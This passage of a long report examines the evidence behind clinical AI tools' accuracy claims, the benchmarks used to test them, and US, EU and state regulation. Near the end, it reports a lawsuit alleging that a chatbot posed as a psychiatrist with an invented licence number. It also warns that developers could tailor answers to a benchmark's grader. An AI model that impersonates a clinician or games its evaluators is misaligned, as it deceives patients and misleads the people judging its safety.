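The October post by Phull, Doximity's chief medical officer, repeats the July post almost word for word but no longer mentions OpenEvidence in the title or text. Doximity gave no reason for the change. The new version fits the evidence better, because the clinical tools as a group beat the best general models, but the study found no significant difference in severe errors between Doximity and OpenEvidence.

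Two other claims appear in both posts. In the July version, Mullie attributes Ask's different performance to physician review through PeerCheck. But NOHARM didn't test Ask with and without PeerCheck, and the researchers couldn't distinguish Ask's rate of severe errors from the rates of three tools that don't have the programme. Mullie also concludes that the study supports building AI for medicine "rather than adapting general-purpose systems". The study can't support this conclusion, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the four tools are adapted general-purpose systems.

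### The dispute over the retest

OpenEvidence contested Doximity's score. Nadler told Lazarus by email that a rigorous method "does not allow AIs with perfect memories to ask for 're-tests'", and that NOHARM had not gone through peer review.

During the manual test, the maker of one product told the researchers that it was updating its system and asked for a retest. They repeated the test and published both results, without naming the product in the paper. Nadler's remark implies that the product was Doximity Ask. Neither Doximity nor the NOHARM team appears to have answered him in public.

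His point about memory has some merit. A language model doesn't learn from a question just by answering it, but its maker can keep the question. Doximity says that physicians' edits to Ask's answers improve later ones, so a second attempt at the same cases could benefit from the first, though there is no evidence that this happened. The scoring criteria were also not yet public, so the company would have had to work out the right advice for itself.

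Luck can also inflate an advertised score, because a system's score varies somewhat from one run to the next. The better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the system's true level. If the standard deviation were two points, a company that advertised the better of two scores would overstate its product's performance by about 1.1 points on average. Publishing both scores solves this problem if readers look at both.

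The dispute affects only the manual test, and therefore Doximity's first place. The retest does not affect the API results, for which the researchers asked the clinical companies not to store the questions. Nadler is correct about peer review, but his complaint applies equally to Feng's preprint, which his company recommends as a standard.

### What physicians choose

On 20 July, OpenEvidence issued a press release based on NOHARM, headlined "Physicians Choose OpenEvidence Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined". The headline is based on the part of the randomised study in which physicians could use anything they liked. They used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their plans and "every other external AI" for 19.8%.

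The word "external", which the headline leaves out, changes the meaning. The researchers had supplied their own chat window for GPT-5.4, and physicians could evidently use it in this part of the study too. The paper gives enough numbers to work out roughly how often they did:

- In the whole study, 72 physicians sent GPT-5.4 at least one message, on a total of 222 cases.
- Each physician wrote two plans in the part that assigned them GPT-5.4, so at most 144 of the 222 cases belong there.
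- The rules banned AI for the plans with conventional resources, so the other 78 or more must belong to the free-choice part, unless some physicians broke the rules.

That is at least 39% of the 202 free-choice plans. Physicians therefore seem to have used a general-purpose model far more often than OpenEvidence, and the headline appears to be wrong.

The GPT-5.4 window was right in front of the physicians, and this kind of convenience is why popularity is weak evidence of quality. People use tools that are close at hand, that they already have an account for and that are free. OpenEvidence is free, while UpToDate Expert AI requires a paid subscription. The researchers also recruited through social media and academic mailing lists, so these 101 physicians may not have had typical habits.

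In the same release, OpenEvidence called such choices "revealed preference", the economist's term for preferences inferred from what people choose. It added that a physician knows "within a handful of queries" whether an AI is good enough. Suppose one tool makes a severe error in 3% of cases and another in 9%, roughly the rates of the best clinical tool and the best general model in NOHARM. A physician who asked each tool five questions would see no severe errors from the first 86% of the time (0.97⁵) and none from the second 62% of the time (0.91⁵). Most physicians would see no severe errors from either tool, even if they recognised every error. In practice they would miss some, especially omissions, which leave nothing visibly wrong on the screen.

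A physician can judge within a few questions whether a tool is fast, readable and well referenced, so OpenEvidence's popularity is decent evidence that it does well on these qualities.

The release also includes advice to take NOHARM's benchmark results "with a grain of salt". Just over six weeks later, the company was advertising that Darwin had outperformed three general models on NOHARM.

### Health products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

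Claims by the developers of general-purpose models deserve the same scrutiny. OpenAI's consumer product, ChatGPT Health, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies in a structured test cited by Jia and colleagues. Kucharski quotes OpenAI's response that the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases when it was allowed to.

The 80% measures how often ChatGPT asked a question, not how often it then gave the right advice. Assuming the concerning cases were the missed emergencies and ChatGPT asked for context in 80% of them, correct advice after every question would have reduced the share of emergencies missed from 51.6% to about 10%. Correct advice after only half the questions would have reduced it to about 31%. Others can check OpenAI's result because OpenAI used the original researchers' public dataset.

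None of the three large comparisons tested ChatGPT for Healthcare or Claude for Healthcare, the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to hospitals. The researchers tested GPT and Claude through APIs, without whatever the hospital versions add. Claude's win over OpenEvidence at NYU and the NOHARM results are therefore not measurements of Claude for Healthcare.

Google's results show that the gap between a model and a product can be large. The NYU physicians gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest average score of any system (3.62 out of 4), but gave Google's AI Overview only 3.27. Google's most impressive clinical result, in its trial with cardiologists, came from AMIE, an experimental system that, like Darwin, most doctors don't use.

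### Reading a new announcement

On 29 November 2026, the medical news and education company Medscape announced that its Clarus model had scored 88.6% on the revised version of NOHARM and 85.0% on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark built from clinicians' real chats. It said its competitors' best published scores were 86.2% and 69.2%, respectively.

| Question | Medscape's announcement |
|---|---|
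| Which version? | Clarus, an "underlying" model, which may differ from the Medscape product that a physician opens |
| Which task? | Advice on written outpatient consultations, and answers to health questions from clinicians |
| Compared with what? | Competitors' published scores, but not those of OpenEvidence's Darwin |
| Measured by whom? | Apparently Medscape itself |
| How large is the uncertainty? | No margin of error accompanies the scores |

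The third question makes the biggest difference. In September, OpenEvidence had claimed 87.2% for Darwin on NOHARM and 82.7% on HealthBench Professional. Counting those scores shrinks Medscape's lead from 2.4 points to 1.4 on NOHARM, and from 15.8 to 2.3 on HealthBench Professional. Medscape might object that Darwin is only a research preview, but then it should say which of its own products runs on Clarus.

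If Medscape ran NOHARM itself, it had only the public part of the benchmark, which is 30 original cases and their variants. If a system's scores vary across cases with a standard deviation of, say, 15 points, the margin of error on a 30-case average is 1.96 × 15 / √30, or about 5 points either way. Comparing two systems on the same cases can narrow that margin, but a lead of 1.4 points would probably still fall well within it. A hospital could reasonably add Clarus to its list of tools to test, but it has no good reason yet to rank Clarus above LiSA or Darwin.

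## What proof do regulators and hospitals ask for?

In the United States, a company can sell physicians an AI tool that recommends treatments without first showing a regulator that the recommendations are right, as long as the tool qualifies for an exemption in medical device law. Whether it qualifies depends mostly on what the software is for. European rules require more proof before sale, and hospitals can negotiate with vendors for the proof they want.

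### Which AI tools does the FDA regulate?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician decide on diagnosis or treatment. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

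1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history, a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

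The fourth criterion requires that physicians be able to check an answer, not that they do check it or that it is accurate. The FDA recommends that companies describe the data behind a tool and the results of any validation studies, but it accepts other approaches. Checking sources also does little to catch omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. For example, a physician can use a citation to confirm a dose but not to find a test that the tool left out.

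The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, according to National Law Review (2026), and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The 2022 guidance clearly treated such software as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Now the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. However, the FDA leaves open how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

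The FDA also no longer lists time-critical decisions under the third criterion, but this matters less than it seems. The agency still holds that software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry can't review the software's reasoning. A tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore be exempt from the device rules, while one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't.

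### A drug dose and a brain scan

The table applies the criteria to the earlier question about apixaban, where the right dose was 2.5 mg twice a day, and to software that identifies the type of stroke from a CT scan.

| Criterion | Apixaban dose with a citation | Type of stroke from a CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met: age, weight and creatinine are ordinary medical information | Not met |
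| Medical information | Met: the drug's label | Not met |
| Recommendation to a professional | Probably met: the FDA's examples include drug advice that follows the label | Not met: the software gives a specific diagnosis |
| Basis open to review | Met if the answer shows the label's rule and the patient details it used | Not met if the decision is urgent |
| Likely status | Not a device | Device |

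Even if the FDA considered "2.5 mg twice a day" a directive rather than a recommendation, the new policy would probably still protect the tool, because the label gives only one dose for this patient.

Software that analyses the scan is regulated because it fails the first criterion, even if it offers a ranked list of diagnoses or a radiologist confirms the result. But if a radiologist describes the scan in words and the software suggests a diagnosis from the description, the FDA might not enforce the rules. One product can therefore have both regulated and unregulated functions. For example, a tool that answers drug questions would gain a regulated function if its maker added a feature for diagnosing photographs of rashes.

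The FDA decides whether a model is a medical device based on its intended use, which it judges largely from what the company claims. None of the criteria mentions how the developer trained the model. Neuro-VL, the specialised model for brain scans, and GPT-5.4 would both be devices, and face stricter rules, if a company sold them for diagnosing strokes. GPT-5.4 would generally not be a device if the company sold it as an assistant for all kinds of tasks, even if some doctors used it on scans.

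The choice of sources has some legal importance because the second criterion covers peer-reviewed studies, guidelines and similarly verified information. The criterion is easier to meet with a curated collection than with a search of the open web, but a general model can be set up to search the same guidelines.

The rules also depend on the intended user. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products. In late June 2026, the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared a product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by a clinician. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), it was the first cleared product in which patients interact directly with a large language model.

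### Stricter rules and fewer products in Europe

European Union law has no direct equivalent of the Cures Act exemption, so software intended for decisions about an individual patient's diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, even if the doctor can check its sources. An independent body usually has to assess it before sale. As in the United States, classification depends on the software's intended purpose, not on whether the underlying model is medical or general.

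The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, written after a political agreement in May 2026, concludes that AI-enabled medical devices fall under both the Act and the EU's medical device rules. The high-risk duties for these devices were delayed by one year and now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

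The transition rule could discourage improvements. A company that lawfully sells a device before that date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. If regulators count a new base model as such a change, a company that replaces its base model every few months would quickly lose this protection.

OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK in April 2026. According to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*, the company cited uncertainty about how regulators would treat AI systems. The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, and its high-risk duties had not yet taken effect in the EU, so existing medical device law may have been at least as big an obstacle.

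Other clinical tools are still available. Wolters Kluwer's British website offers UpToDate Expert AI to subscribing professionals and to clinicians in selected health systems whose institutions subscribe. iatroX lists DR.INFO, made by Synduct, as a certified medical device available in the EU and the UK, with a free version and a paid one at €9.92 a month. Certification means that a product has met the legal requirements for sale, but it doesn't show that DR.INFO gives better answers than OpenEvidence or GPT.

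### What did US states add in 2026?

From January to the summer of 2026, 22 states passed 33 AI laws that affect health care, according to Manatt Health. Many concern chatbots, insurers or psychotherapy. The table combines Manatt's list with California's later laws, described in Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

| State | In force | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 503) | 1 January 2027 | Developers document how they evaluated a decision support system; developers and providers take reasonable steps against biased effects |
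| California (AB 1979) | 1 January 2027 | Providers take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians keep their independent judgment |
| Colorado and Maine | 12 August and 29 July 2026 | Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Mental health professionals review and approve services that involve AI |
| Louisiana and Rhode Island | 1 August and 22 June 2026 | Providers tell patients when AI records or documents a visit |

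Delaware also barred AI systems from holding a licence as a physician or nurse (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, 2026). An older Texas law, in force since January, requires providers to tell patients in writing when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment (Awesome Capital, *4 states regulating AI in healthcare*, 2026).

None of these laws sets a minimum accuracy. California's SB 503 comes closest, because developers will have to disclose how they evaluated a system's performance and limitations. The law is mainly about bias, but a hospital could also use these disclosures to judge accuracy. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome them, since developers have generally been unwilling to provide this information. The law covers AI systems whose output aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it appears to apply equally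 to GPT and OpenEvidence when a clinic uses them for such decisions.

Federal pressure may keep other states from going as far. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's broad AI law in court, and the Justice Department supported the challenge. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one that exempts health providers from most of its requirements.

### What can a company claim in an advertisement?

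The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. For health claims, this usually means scientific evidence. A company that advertises its tool as more accurate than ChatGPT should therefore already have a suitable comparison of the two. A research model's exam score wouldn't be enough if customers get a different model.

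The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case against OpenEvidence, Wolters Kluwer, Doximity or AMBOSS over such claims. Manatt Health found no new FTC activity on health AI between the first quarter of 2026 and the summer.

Texas took the clearest enforcement action against a medical AI company. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, had advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. In September 2024, the state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

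That claim would have been very hard to support. If a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe hallucinations, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate of one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination.

Other state actions concern AI that poses as a clinician. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. Since July, Tennessee has banned companies from advertising that an AI can act as a licensed mental health professional. Neither the lawsuit nor the ban would help a hospital judge which of two tools is more accurate.

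### What do hospitals ask for?

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary recommendations for using AI. The two organisations advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, check that it works for local patients, monitor it after installation and report safety problems.

Privacy concerns can stop a hospital from buying a tool before anyone assesses the tool's accuracy. MaineHealth couldn't reach acceptable terms with OpenEvidence on a business associate agreement, the contract that covers patient data. In *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, MaineHealth warns staff that the agreement OpenEvidence offers to individual users doesn't cover the health system's data. A doctor could easily accept that agreement and mistakenly think it covers patient data.

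Hospitals depend heavily on whatever evidence of accuracy the vendor chooses to provide. In May 2026, Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, released an evaluation method aimed at the hospital committees that oversee AI. *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care* describes how the company checks whether answers are faithful to its own clinical content, whether they rest on trusted knowledge and how the system behaves under stress and uncertainty. These checks are useful, but the first can't reveal an error in UpToDate's own text. The company also designs and runs the evaluation itself.

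A federal rule requires certified health record software to have "model cards", which describe how a decision support algorithm works. Manatt Health reports that the government has proposed dropping this requirement and had not made a final decision by the summer. If the government drops it, hospitals outside California would have to rely more on their contracts for this information.

Monitoring matters because a product can change after the hospital has tested it. A hospital could keep 100 of its own cases private and rerun them after each update. Three new failures with no improvements could easily be due to chance, since six would be needed for statistical significance under McNemar's test. The hospital should still read the three failed answers, because one may contain a dangerous omission.

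#### Who pays when the advice is wrong?

Vendors' standard terms leave nearly all the risk with the customer. The table compares OpenEvidence's API terms (2024) with UpToDate's *Developer Portal and Content Browser License Agreement* (2026).

| | OpenEvidence, March 2024 | UpToDate, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patient data | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Guarantee of accuracy | None | None |
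| Maximum liability | $100 | $100 |
| Claims by third parties | Customer covers the company's costs | Customer covers claims about its own products that use the content |
| Notice when the model changes | Not promised | Not promised |

Under such terms, a hospital that lost a million-dollar lawsuit over a missed cancer could recover at most $100 from the vendor, as far as the law allows such a limit. Large hospitals can negotiate better terms. OpenEvidence must have agreed to different terms with Cedars-Sinai, where it can read patients' records.

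Courts are still working out how to divide responsibility between the doctor, the hospital and the vendor, according to Lazarus. States had introduced about 20 bills on AI liability by the summer, and Manatt Health found that none had passed. California's legislature later approved AB 2575, which would have limited vendors' use of the defence that the clinician should have overruled the AI. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. In his veto message, he objected to a separate provision protecting clinicians from retaliation for overruling an AI and didn't discuss the liability provision, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

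The FDA's exemption could increase the physician's legal risk. A company keeps its tool outside device regulation by leaving the final decision to the physician. If a patient sues, the company can then argue that the physician made the decision.

### Who decides which tools researchers can test?

OpenEvidence's 2024 web page *Your API to Medical AI* offered developers a pay-per-use API, but in 2025 the NYU team had to type in its questions by hand. Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, told Palmer in July 2026 that OpenEvidence would give researchers access "case by case", and only if it could advise them on how to do the test properly. He ruled out multiple-choice benchmarks. Doximity's chief executive said his company would be "selective".

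Some control is reasonable because a company can point out mistakes such as damaged formatting. But its advice becomes a veto if researchers who reject it lose access.

OpenEvidence's published API terms create further obstacles. Customers may not use the answers to develop competing AI models, which could deter hospital research groups that also build their own systems, although the terms don't forbid publishing test results. The company can also use submitted questions to improve its service unless the customer opts out by email, so a team with a private benchmark would need to opt out before its first test.

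Under UpToDate's licence, organisations that aren't customers can use it for 30 days, from within the United States, and only to decide whether to buy it. A university that wanted to publish a comparison would presumably need separate permission.

Even the ordinary product can be difficult to try. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who couldn't assess OpenEvidence's sources because she lacked the identification number issued to US clinicians. This requirement excludes some of the people best able to find faults, since evaluating sources is part of a librarian's job.

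### Should testing be compulsory?

Nadler told Palmer that the safety of these tools needs evidence at "FDA-grade research levels", and Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer said that no model should be used without proper vetting. Neither executive was calling for a new law. Ethan Goh, who directs the research network behind NOHARM, argued that companies have little reason to publicise harm when so much investment is at stake. Under a voluntary system, companies can also decline tests they expect to do badly on.

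Cost is a weak objection to automated tests. A full NOHARM run costs at most about $400 for a large model, so testing four products every month would cost less than $20,000 a year. Building the benchmark is more expensive, but many products can share that cost. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions three times each, which would take about 425 hours at two minutes per rating. Cost is a much stronger objection to trials that follow patients, which a small company could hardly afford for every update.

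Speed is a more serious problem, because a product may have changed by the time a regulator approves it. Utah is trying a gradual approach in a pilot where an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review a monthly sample of 5–10%.

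This lets the state check a tool while patients use it, but the first stage is small. By the same 3/*n* rule, 250 renewals without a serious error could still mean a serious error rate of up to 1.2%. In April, Utah's medical licensing board demanded that the state suspend the pilot, partly because nobody had consulted the board before it began. The state declined, noting that physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

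The hardest objection to a compulsory benchmark is that the benchmark could be bad. OpenEvidence trailed on HealthBench when language models applied written criteria, but led when physicians compared answers to HealthBench questions. The same product could therefore have met or missed a legal pass mark depending on how it was graded. A pass mark would also give developers a strong reason to tailor answers to the grader instead of the physician.

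Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring companies that sell clinical AI tools to give qualified researchers API access to the version clinicians use, announce major updates and let the researchers publish their findings. This could start before anyone agrees on a single best benchmark, although some poor tests would still attract attention. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five independent organisations to assess AI models, which could try this approach if it includes clinical tools. Hospitals can make the same access a condition of buying without waiting for a law.
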